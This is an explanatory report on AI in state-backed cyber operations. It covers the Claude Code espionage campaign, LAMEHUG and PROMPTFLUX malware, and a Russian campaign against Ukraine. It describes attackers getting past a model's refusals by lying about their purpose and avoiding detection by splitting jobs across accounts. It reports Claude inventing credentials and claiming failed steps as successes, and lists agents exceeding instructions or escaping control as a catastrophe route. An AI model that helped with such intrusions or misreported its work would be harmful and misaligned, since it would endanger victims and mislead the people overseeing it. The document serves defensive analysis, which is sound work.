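# AI in State Cyber Operations and the Risk from Near-Future AI Systems

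## How intrusions work and how AI entered them

Cyber operations are attempts to spy on, steal from or damage other people's computer systems through a network. Governments and criminals have run them for decades. Since at least 2023, some have used large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which produces text and code in response to written requests. At first, people did the hacking and asked the model for help. Since late 2025, some groups have handed much of the work to AI agents, language models that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal.

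The change matters for everyday security. It also bears on a larger worry that, as AI systems grow more capable, cyber conflict between states could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning mass death or an irreversible loss of control over AI systems.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system and whatever the intruder does once inside. Suppose a government wants the plans for a patrol ship that a neighbouring country has ordered. It gives the job of stealing them to a state-backed group, meaning a hacking group that works for a government or with its support. The example is fictional, but its steps are typical, and Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes what attackers use language models for at nearly every step.

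The group begins by choosing a target. The neighbour's navy guards its computers well, but the shipyard that will build the vessel has the same plans and a small IT department for its 600 employees. A language model can read public tenders and list the yard's suppliers, some of which may be even easier to break into. It can also work out from open sources who makes decisions at a defence company and who reports to whom. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series by the company's threat analysts on the misuse of AI, describes this use.

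The group then does reconnaissance to learn who works at the yard, what software it runs and which of its machines can be reached from the internet. Much of this information is public but scattered, and much of it is in a foreign language. A model can translate staff profiles, extract the names of software products from job advertisements and explain which published flaws affect those products.

Attackers commonly get in by deceiving a person or by exploiting a flaw in software. The deception is typically a phishing email that leads an employee to give up a password or open a harmful file. Clumsy grammar used to give many such emails away, but an AI model can write in the employee's own language, match a supplier's tone, and keep up a friendly correspondence before the attacker sends the harmful file. A software flaw that lets an attacker do what the software should prevent is called a vulnerability.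 An exploit is a program or method that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a software update that fixes one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know of before the software's maker has a fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence published in February 2026, found particularly strong evidence that AI helps people discover vulnerabilities. In the final of a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real-world software.

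The group now controls one laptop in the yard's purchasing office, but the plans are on a server that this laptop cannot reach, so the intruders have to move through the network. They find out which machines exist, obtain administrator rights and set up a second way in, in case someone notices the first. This stage used to demand experience, because every company's network is different. A model can summarise configuration files, explain an unfamiliar system or interpret an error message after a failed attempt. Microsoft observed in March 2026 that AI sped up intruders' decisions at this stage but did not carry out the movement itself.

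In the last stage, the group steals the files it wants. The server holds two million files, and copying them all would attract attention, so the group can use a model to sort and summarise them and pick out the few thousand worth taking. If the government had wanted to delay the ship instead, the group could have used the same access to erase the plans or halt the machines that cut the steel.

Skilled people can do all of this without AI. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, in speed, scale or depth. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, up to early 2026 AI had mainly increased the speed or scale of existing kinds of attack. It was unclear how much AI had increased the number of attacks, since better detection could also explain the rise.

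### Espionage, theft and sabotage

The shipyard attack is espionage, because the intruders want information and want nobody to know they have it. In theft, intruders make money by emptying an account, selling the data or demanding a ransom for it. In sabotage, they try to destroy data or stop something from working.

A defender who finds an intruder partway through a network often cannot tell whether the goal is espionage or sabotage, because the early stages look much the same. Recorded Future's *2026 State of Security* (2026), a yearly assessment by a firm that sells threat intelligence, describes pre-positioning, in which a state-backed group gains access to a telephone or power network and quietly maintains it. The group may use that access to spy for years, then use it for sabotage when a war begins. Recorded Future warned that this makes preparation harder to distinguish from attack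 and miscalculation in a crisis more likely.

Some groups also disguise their aim. Iran-based hackers have made destructive attacks on Israeli targets look like ransomware, the criminal software that locks victims' files until they pay. The same firm identified ransomware gangs that took direct orders from Russian state security services.

A group's aim also affects how useful automation is to it, as John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told CyberScoop for *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle*. Spies may gain little from an AI agent's speed if the agent is easier to detect and defenders catch it. Detection matters less to a thief who needs only an hour inside a network. Hultquist expected AI to help small criminal groups more, on average, than states.

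### Three levels of AI involvement

Since the stages hardly vary, the most useful way to compare cases is to ask who did the work.

In an assisted operation, people do the work and ask AI for help with parts of it. A member of the group breaks into the shipyard's network by hand and consults a model along the way, much as a programmer would when writing code.

In an agent-run operation, AI agents carry out most of the steps, while people choose targets and approve key decisions. For example, hackers might name a shipyard as the target, and the agents would probe its machines, try exploits and report back, perhaps stopping for a person's approval before copying ship plans. Such an operation usually requires an agent framework, software that splits a task among AI agents, gives them tools and tracks their progress.

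An unattended operation runs from finding the flaw to entering the system with no person involved once someone has started it.

Lawyers have drawn a similar division. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) asked when a civilian hacker takes a direct part in a war and so loses legal protection from attack. They compared three volunteers: one who drafts an attack script with a model's help, one who approves each step that an agent proposes, and one who sets up a system of agents and then leaves it alone. Existing rules can deal with the first two, because a person still performs or authorises the harmful act. In the third case, the system makes the decisive choices after the volunteer has left, and the current test classes the volunteer's conduct as indirect, alongside weapons production and scientific research, which Saito and colleagues regard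 as a failure of the test.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) draws a similar line, counting a system as an autonomous weapon only if it selects targets and actions without real-time human approval of the individual engagement. Real operations fall between these cases. A person may approve three decisions out of a thousand, and whether that amounts to control depends on which three and how well the person understood them. More autonomy also does not necessarily mean more harm, since a patient team with a chatbot can do more damage than an unattended program that breaks into a badly protected web server.

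People stayed involved for so long mostly because AI agents were unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists typical failures in long attacks: agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors without help.

### Who can see what

Placing a case at one of these levels requires knowing what the AI did. Three kinds of observer supply nearly all the public evidence, and none sees a whole operation.

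An AI company's logs show what users typed and what its model answered. They are the best evidence there is of what an attacker wanted from AI, but they don't show what the attacker did outside the company's service. For example, Google watched a group in China that it calls Temp.HEX use Gemini, Google's language model, to compile information on particular people, including some in Pakistan. Shortly afterwards, similar targets in Pakistan appeared in the group's campaign, but Google did not see the group attack the people it had researched.

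An AI company also cannot see what attackers do with a competitor's model, or with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. The developer of an open-weight model gets no logs from these copies, so it loses the monitoring that, along with training and filters, makes up its safeguards against misuse. Other attackers use commercial models but hide who they are. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how they get anonymous access through resellers and automated account registration. Company reports probably also overrepresent careless attackers. Google wrote in February that it had disrupted campaigns because of the attackers' own security mistakes, and a group that makes fewer mistakes is less likely to appear in such a report.

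Security firms examine victims' computers, collect malicious programs and watch the servers attackers use. They can establish what happened to the victim, but they often have to infer what part AI played. In May Google, which is a security firm as well as an AI company, reported a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had built with the help of an AI model. Google did not think the model was Gemini, so it was not relying on Gemini's logs. Its "high confidence" that AI was involved was based on the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Microsoft looks for similar signs, such as emojis that mark success or failure and conversational comments in the code.

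This is reasonable evidence that a model wrote the code. It is much weaker evidence about who found the flaw, and it cannot show how much of the code a person corrected. The absence of such signs is only weak evidence that a person wrote the code, since an attacker can delete the comments.

Security firms also choose what to publish. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, analysed a dataset of public threat reports and found that firms neglected attacks on civil society groups, which cannot pay for high-end protection. Firms study only some threats and publish on only some of those, preferring sophisticated attacks on prominent victims. The researchers concluded that such reporting serves as advertising as much as intelligence. An AI-run attack on a famous company is the sort of case that firms tend to publish.

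Governments can intercept communications, recruit informants and share intelligence with allies. This gives them the best basis for attribution, which means judging who carried out an attack and supporting that judgement with evidence. They seldom publish their evidence because doing so would reveal how they got it. When they do name a culprit, they tend to release the conclusion without the proof, and the timing may suit their diplomacy.

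The views are most useful when combined. In early 2024 Microsoft watched the infrastructure of known hacking groups and passed its leads to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which could then check its own accounts. Google can sometimes combine both views itself. It saw a group that it could not attribute ask Gemini for particular email addresses and, soon afterwards, send phishing emails to all of them.

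Commercial interests influence much of this material. On 16 November 2026 Google published findings about autonomous attacks and, on the same day, promoted its own AI defence product in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026). An AI company has conflicting motives, since it may want to show either that its model gives attackers little help or that the model is powerful and the company's monitoring works. Recorded Future complained in *AI Malware* that other vendors had announced four "first-ever" AI attacks between July and November 2025 on evidence that outsiders could not verify. Its own yearly assessment ends its chapters with lists of the products it sells. These motives are a good reason to look for a second source, though not a press summary, which can introduce errors. CyberScoop's article on Google's February findings, for example, said a North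 Korean group consulted Gemini "multiple days a week", when Google had written this about UNC795, a group in China.

### From the first disclosures to 2026

The public record effectively begins on 14 February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft named five state-backed groups that had used OpenAI's models. In Microsoft's names for such groups, Blizzard means Russia, Sleet means North Korea, Sandstorm means Iran and Typhoon means China.

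Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gives the fuller account. Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence unit that other firms call APT28 or Fancy Bear, asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which may have been related to the war in Ukraine. North Korea's Emerald Sleet looked for think tanks and experts on North Korea and generated text suitable for phishing emails to them. Iran's Crimson Sandstorm drafted several phishing emails, including one that posed as an international development agency and another that tried to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. Of the two Chinese groups, Charcoal Typhoon wanted help with scripts and translation. Salmon Typhoon used the model much like a search engine to research intelligence agencies and well-known people, and the model refused its request for malicious code.

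In all of these cases, AI assisted with fairly ordinary work, and OpenAI closed the accounts. OpenAI judged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that GPT-4, its best model at the time, offered attackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could get from public tools without AI. Microsoft had not seen any particularly novel attacks either. These disclosures cover only the use of OpenAI's models in 2023 by five groups, which Microsoft presented as a sample of the 160 state actors it was already tracking. They don't show whether other groups used AI, or whether any group used other developers' models.

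Two years later, state-backed groups were using AI more heavily. Google reported on 12 February 2026 that it had observed them using Gemini at every stage of an attack in the last quarter of 2025. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a response from the target. It also used Gemini to search for official email addresses, research possible business partners who could provide a pretext for contact, and debug its malware. The North Korean group UNC2970, which poses as corporate recruiters to reach people in the defence industry, had Gemini gather information on major defence and security companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries. These details would help its false recruiters sound genuine.

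There were early signs of interest in agents. China's APT31 told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out an agent tool called Hexstrike, and asked it to analyze test results against specific targets in the United States. Google had still seen no state-backed group achieve a breakthrough that changed the overall threat. It could say this with some authority about Gemini, but knew much less about the use of other models. The main exception to the pattern was a Chinese espionage campaign in September 2025 that used Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic.

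Recorded Future published its assessment on the same day as Google and similarly concluded that 2025 "was not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber operations". It based this conclusion on its own five-level scale, the AI Malware Maturity Model.

| Level | What attackers do with AI | A case that Recorded Future places there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experimenting | Build prototypes and demonstrations | PromptLock, supposedly the first AI ransomware, which turned out to come from an academic project |
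| 2. Adopting | Use AI for familiar chores such as phishing emails, target research and code | OSSTUN, a tool for controlling infected machines that China's APT41 developed with Gemini |
| 3. Optimizing | Build a model into the attack, so that it supplies commands or code in near real time | Lamehug, a program for stealing information that Ukraine's cyber emergency team discovered; analysts link it to APT28 |
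| 4. Transforming | Use AI-first frameworks that plan several steps, with a person in the loop | The Claude Code campaign, whose place here is contested |
| 5. Scaling | Run whole campaigns through agents with no human oversight | None verified |

Most known cases sat at Levels 1 to 3, which correspond roughly to assisted operations. Level 4 is close to an agent-run operation. Level 5 is stricter than the unattended category, because it requires whole campaigns at scale, while a single break-in without human help counts as unattended. The scale also rates software, and an analyst can infer little from a clever program about how much the people behind it achieved. Recorded Future went beyond its own table when it wrote that no attacker had credibly demonstrated a truly AI-orchestrated operation, which was a strong claim given that the Claude Code case was already on its list.

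The February judgements were soon out of date. By May Google had caught a suspected Chinese group using Hexstrike and a second agent framework, with minimal human oversight, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. In September Google warned that criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had noted in February that nobody had reported an end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system in the real world. Nine months later Google reported one, which Otto (2026) described in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* as quick, successful and noisy.

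### Five routes to catastrophic harm

None of the operations described so far came near to a catastrophe. There are five routes by which conflict of this kind could contribute to one as AI systems improve:

1. AI could make the damage larger, so that a group that can now disrupt one water company could disrupt many at once, along with the food supplies and communications that people need to cope.
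2. Models with strong hacking ability could spread, through theft, copying or open release, to groups that no developer can monitor or cut off.
3. Governments that fear falling behind a rival could deploy AI agents before anyone has good reason to think them safe.
4. Agents could exceed their instructions, by breaking into systems that nobody told them to enter or, at the extreme, by escaping human control for good.
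5. A government could mistake an intrusion, or a mere technical failure, for the opening of an attack and respond with force.

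## China, September 2025: an espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days, its investigators uncovered an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They confirmed that a few of the intrusions had succeeded. Nearly all public information about the case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November.

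Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, gave some of the reasons to two subcommittees of the US Congress in December. He cited technical evidence from the network the operators used to disguise their connections, in testimony published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He also said that the targets matched known Chinese interests, and that the operators kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop for *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that there was further evidence he could not disclose.

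The attackers' office hours are weak evidence for the attribution, since anyone can imitate them. The technical evidence could be much stronger, but Anthropic has not published it, so outsiders must take the attribution largely on trust. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a summary of the dispute.

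### The coordinating program

The operators first had to build an agent framework, because Claude Code cannot run an espionage campaign by itself. Klein described the framework as the hardest part of the system and the part that took the most human labour. A coordinating program at its centre split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. It stored the agents' findings and used them to set the next jobs. This record made up for the agents' tendency to lose track in long attacks, and it meant the campaign could stop and resume days later without anyone having to work out where it had left off.

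The agents reached their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to other software. Most of the tools were open-source programs, such as network scanners and password crackers, that security professionals use to test their clients' defences. The operators wrote little new attack software and focused on connecting existing tools. Other groups can get the same components. Later campaigns, including one against 200 organisations in October 2026, had the same design.

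Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this sort of work, and the operators got round that training by misrepresenting their purpose to the model.

### Six phases and a few approvals

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. People did most of the work in the first of them and very little afterwards.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Picked the organisations and entered them into the framework |
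| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and noted possible weaknesses | Reviewed the findings and decided whether to go on |
| 3. Breaking in | Found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested them | Approved the use of an exploit |
| 4. Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and worked out which systems they opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems |
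| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence | Approved what to take |
| 6. Keeping records | Documented the whole attack as it went along | Apparently handed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic estimated in a shorter summary that each target required perhaps four to six critical decisions from a person. The campaign was therefore run mainly by the agent, and people gave their approval rather late, after it had taken several consequential steps on its own. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude wrote an exploit and tested it against the target's systems before a person approved the attack. In its example of a database theft, Claude created a hidden account for later use and downloaded the results before anyone reviewed them. An operator who steps in at that point can still limit the theft.

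### How much of the work was human

Anthropic gave timings for these two examples. Finding and using a flaw took one to four hours of work by Claude and two to ten minutes of work by a person. Extracting data from a database took two to six hours of work by Claude and five to twenty minutes by a person.

The person supervising the break-in contributed about 3% of the combined time if the shortest review (two minutes) went with the shortest run (one hour), and 4% if the longest review (ten minutes) went with the longest run (four hours). Anthropic did not specify how the times pair up, so the human share could range from below 1%, for a two-minute review of a four-hour run, to 14%, for a ten-minute review of a one-hour run.

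| Example | Claude's time | Human time | Human share if short times go with short and long with long | Widest possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3–4% | 1–14% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4–5% | 1–14% |

Anthropic's best-known claim is that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which leaves 10 to 20% for people. That is several times the human share in the examples, but the share in the examples is based on minutes in two selected episodes, while the 80 to 90% is an estimate for the whole campaign. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of activity, the volume of requests and patterns in the logs. Graham described it to Congress as the share of tasks that Claude automated, with human review and direction making up the rest.

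Neither figure is a good measure of what AI contributed. A security tester who leaves an ordinary scanner running overnight also accounts for a tiny share of the total minutes. Both figures leave out the weeks or months it may have taken to build the framework, and anything the operators did away from Claude, such as a day spent checking stolen passwords by hand.

The request rate has similar limits as evidence. At the campaign's peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's summary at first said "thousands of requests per second". Anthropic corrected this the next day, but the wrong figure still circulated after the December hearing, for example in Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person to have typed each request, but a conventional script could have reached it by submitting prepared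 requests that left little for the model to decide. Anthropic's other piece of evidence bears more directly on the model's role. Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, as one would expect if it was analysing stolen files instead of explaining things to a person.

Graham's estimate of uplift is easier to interpret. He thought one operator using Claude had done the work of a ten-person team. He called the estimate preliminary, and it covers only the amount of work, not its quality.

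### Invented results

They were probably worse, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It supplied credentials that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Graham added that it sometimes reported success when it had failed. The operators therefore had to check every finding, which reduced the time they saved through automation.

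Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that these errors might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. This is plausible, although well-defended targets would also explain it. Errors probably hurt an attacker more at some stages than at others. A program can check a password by trying it, though a failed attempt may alert the defender. Checking a claim that a document is secret or valuable is much harder, and the operators needed someone who knew the subject to do it.

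AI agents soon became more reliable in tests. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Mozilla, told the same hearing about a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network. Of the vulnerabilities the agent reported, 82% were valid, so an attacker relying on it would still waste effort on nearly one in five. In August 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) still described invented results as an obstacle to fully autonomous operations. Three months later Google reported the first unattended attack, so invented results evidently do not stop every operation.

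### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Security researchers began to criticise the report within a day of its publication. Many objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack that defenders can search for in their own systems, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers. Without these, Murray explained, an organisation cannot find out whether the same campaign reached it. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, saw nothing in the report that defenders could act on. The report did not name the open-source tools, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical details.

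Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has agreements. Graham later confirmed this to Congress and said that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Private sharing protects the recipients, but it does not protect other companies or let outside researchers test Anthropic's account.

MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, has an entry on the campaign, but it adds no independent evidence that any of it happened. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, puts the case into terms that defenders use. It lists more than twenty techniques, citing the same single source for each, and describes the group as an espionage actor with a likely link to China.

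The figure of 80 to 90% drew the most disbelief. It refers to the share of the work that Claude did, not how often Claude did it well. By Anthropic's own account, much of the work was wrong and most of the attacks failed. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, misread the figure when he asked, in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else had to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. His broader doubt that an AI agent could chain together so many steps with so little help was more reasonable at the time.

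Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, shared that doubt. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, she described the operation as a hybrid in which the AI coordinated the work and people supervised the critical decisions, and she thought existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. But much of this argument was about the word "autonomous", since her description of who did what is close to Anthropic's, and Klein himself called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The full title of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) similarly describes the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

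Later tests bear on the factual part of the disagreement. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that, over the eighteen months to early 2026, the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. In July 2026, British and American government testers reported that the strongest closed models, with some safeguards switched off, could finish a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six or seven attempts out of ten. The attack would take a human expert about twenty hours. These results show that AI agents can chain many steps together without help. Although they don't prove that Claude did so in September 2025, when models were weaker, they make Anthropic's account considerably more believable than when Tentler and Mitrokotsa commented.

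The critics had a stronger case that the attacks themselves were ordinary. Beaumont said the attackers had invented nothing new, and Graham agreed that the campaign had produced no fundamentally novel techniques. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, also called the attacks trivial, but he worried that AI had largely coordinated them. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) said the main change was that people had moved from carrying out the attack to supervising it. The think tank concluded that such operations exploit existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and do not make sound defences obsolete. This implies that the design is dangerous more because one operator can attack many organisations than because of any single attack.

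Ars Technica asked what use the automation was if so few attempts succeeded, and whether traditional methods would have breached more of the targets. Nobody has the comparison needed to answer this, but an attacker can tolerate a low success rate if each attempt takes little work. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* describes Chinese groups that operate much like businesses, attacking widely and selling what they steal to government and commercial customers. For such a group, a handful of successes in 30 attempts might be worth one operator's time, especially as Anthropic said the successes included major technology companies and government agencies. That depends on what the group stole, though, and IAPS noted that the operation's actual impact is unknown.

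Some critics suspected Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had his own interest in the matter, since Meta had pioneered the release of open-weight models. Anthropic did draw some conclusions that suited it. Graham argued in his testimony for limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But the company also admitted that attackers had got past its safeguards and that its model had invented results, both of which reflect poorly on its product.

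Nobody outside Anthropic could verify its percentage or its attribution. According to Lawfare (2026), the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack resulted from new AI capabilities or from conventional methods. Lawfare also published a proposal for an independent AI Security Review Board, with full-time members from government, industry and civil society, to investigate the role of AI in real incidents. With access to the logs and the victims, such a board could have checked both of Anthropic's claims.

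The choice of model also puzzled people. The Grugq, a well-known pseudonymous security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers had to use Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that the hackers wanted to be caught, to show Washington what they could do. That is hard to reconcile with their efforts to disguise their connections. Graham thought they probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. If so, they accepted a higher risk of exposure to use a better tool.

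### Detection and account bans

Using Claude exposed the attackers, because one of Anthropic's automated detectors for signs of malicious use prompted a human investigation. The company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its detectors and began to develop systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic has continued to publish its findings, including in a wider report on misuse in September 2026.

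The operators spread the work over many accounts, and each small job looked harmless by itself, so only the pattern across jobs revealed the campaign. Anthropic noticed it within two weeks of the first attack activity it could confirm. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, considered this fast by ordinary standards but still too slow, because an AI agent can attempt a great deal in two weeks. He also argued that the victims could not see the opening stages, which took place inside Anthropic's systems. That is true of the planning and exploit writing, but Claude's scans reached the victims' own networks. An alert defender could have noticed them, particularly as security products already recognise many of the open-source tools used.

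A ban also has less effect on intrusions that have already succeeded. A hidden account in a victim's database still works after the attacker loses access to Claude. There were signs that the operators had passed continuing access to victims' systems to other teams, who may not have needed Claude. For those victims, Anthropic's notification mattered more than the ban, because someone still had to find and remove the intruders.

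The greatest weakness of this defence is that attackers can avoid it by running an open-weight model on their own machines, where no developer can ban them. *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* attributes the discovery entirely to the group's use of a proprietary model, whose developer could see the activity and cut it off. That may go too far, since a victim might also have discovered the intrusion. In September 2025, an open-weight model would probably have been a much less capable agent, but the gap had narrowed by July 2026. In the British and American test of a 32-step attack, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got through 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

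## Russia, 2025 to 2026: espionage malware written and rebuilt with AI

Hackers linked to Russian military intelligence were using an open-weight model against Ukraine before the Claude Code campaign began. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned that emails appearing to come from a ministry official were circulating among government bodies. The attachment contained a program for stealing documents, which CERT-UA named LAMEHUG in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025). The attackers sent the emails from a hacked account and controlled the program through legitimate servers they had also hacked.

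By the following summer, a second Russian group spying on Ukraine, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, was using AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognised it. This saved the group a great deal of repeated work, whereas LAMEHUG had used AI for a job that a programmer could easily have done.

### A program that requested its own commands

LAMEHUG contained plain-English descriptions of the commands it needed, whereas spyware normally contains the commands themselves. It sent these descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran whatever commands the model returned on the victim's computer. It requested commands to record details of the machine and its network, and others to gather office documents, PDFs and text files from the folders where most people keep them. LAMEHUG then sent the collected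 material to the attackers.

LAMEHUG reached the model through Hugging Face, a company that makes open models available online, so the attackers did not host it themselves. Google says the program probably used stolen access tokens. Google calls the program PROMPTSTEAL and identified its use in June. It posed as an AI image generator and guided the user through making a picture while it requested commands from the model in the background.

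LAMEHUG was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation, and MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) also lists it as the first known malware with AI built into its attack workflow. Attackers who use a model to prepare code in advance can read and correct it before they send it out, but LAMEHUG obtained part of its code on the victim's computer during the attack, when nobody could check it.

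The main benefit was concealment. Many security products search files for fragments of known malicious code, and LAMEHUG's file did not contain the commands it used to steal data. A model may also phrase the same commands differently each time. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* pointed out that this could help hackers stay on a machine undetected by defenders who look for specific code. The requests to the model also went to a service that many programmers use for legitimate work, so they may have attracted less attention than a connection to an unknown server.

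Otherwise the attackers gained little. The commands were ordinary, and because the descriptions never changed, the model could not influence what the program did next. The model did not receive the results of its commands, so it could not pick a more promising folder or recover from an error. The Record's *New malware uses AI to adapt* reports that Google's researchers considered such methods experimental.

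The design was also fragile. One faulty answer from the model could make the theft fail, since LAMEHUG ran the answers without checking them. Blocking Hugging Face on the network or cancelling the stolen tokens would have stopped the malware. The attackers could hardly have run the model on the victim's computer instead, because a model of that size needs more memory than most office machines have. The unchanging descriptions also gave defenders new text to search for in place of the missing commands.

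CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28 with moderate confidence, and *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from its parent agency, SSSCIP, repeats this judgement. *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that CERT-UA did not give its reasons. Google also named APT28, which lends some support because Google tracks the group itself, but it did not publish its reasoning either. Google disabled assets linked to the activity. The attackers kept developing the malware, and later samples hid their code better and changed how they communicated with the attackers.

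Google described a second program, PROMPTFLUX, in the same report. It was unfinished, could not yet break into anything and probably came from criminals. One version asked Gemini to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour so that security products would not recognise it. PROMPTFLUX had the same weakness as LAMEHUG: each copy contained its instructions and its key to the model, so anyone who found a copy had both. Attackers can avoid this by rewriting the malware on their own systems and sending out only the finished version, as GTG-20006 did.

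### Drone makers, hotel guests and former officials

GTG-20006 appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. The report covers misuse of Claude that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its topics are cyber operations, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of Claude by Chinese firms. Anthropic warns that it selected the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical of misuse.

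The group targeted ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a few in the Middle East, Asia and North Africa. Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations, including some that the group only researched or planned to attack. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) therefore overstates the campaign's reach by saying it "hit" them all. The total number of targets is probably higher than Anthropic's count, though, because the group scanned the email and remote access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

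The group repeatedly sought drone technology. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and targeted a manufacturer of military drones. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, which interprets the camera's images. The operators spent several days taking this software apart and learned the system's design, its hardware parts, which suppliers it relied on, and details of a product the company had not yet announced. This information could help Russia copy the system or find weaknesses in it.

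The group also targeted individuals. It took over WhatsApp accounts, including those of at least two former high-ranking Ukrainian officials, and exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. It suppressed read receipts so the owners would not notice. It used flaws in streaming services to access live video from some victims' cameras.

To reach travellers, the group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It redirected guests' connections to its own servers, which offered malware for Windows computers and for Android and Apple phones. By combining hotel records with data from the guests' devices, it could pick out Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. According to Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), which describes the same campaign, the company had found widespread compromises of Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues in several countries since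 early May 2026. The main Windows malware could record keystrokes, sound and video.

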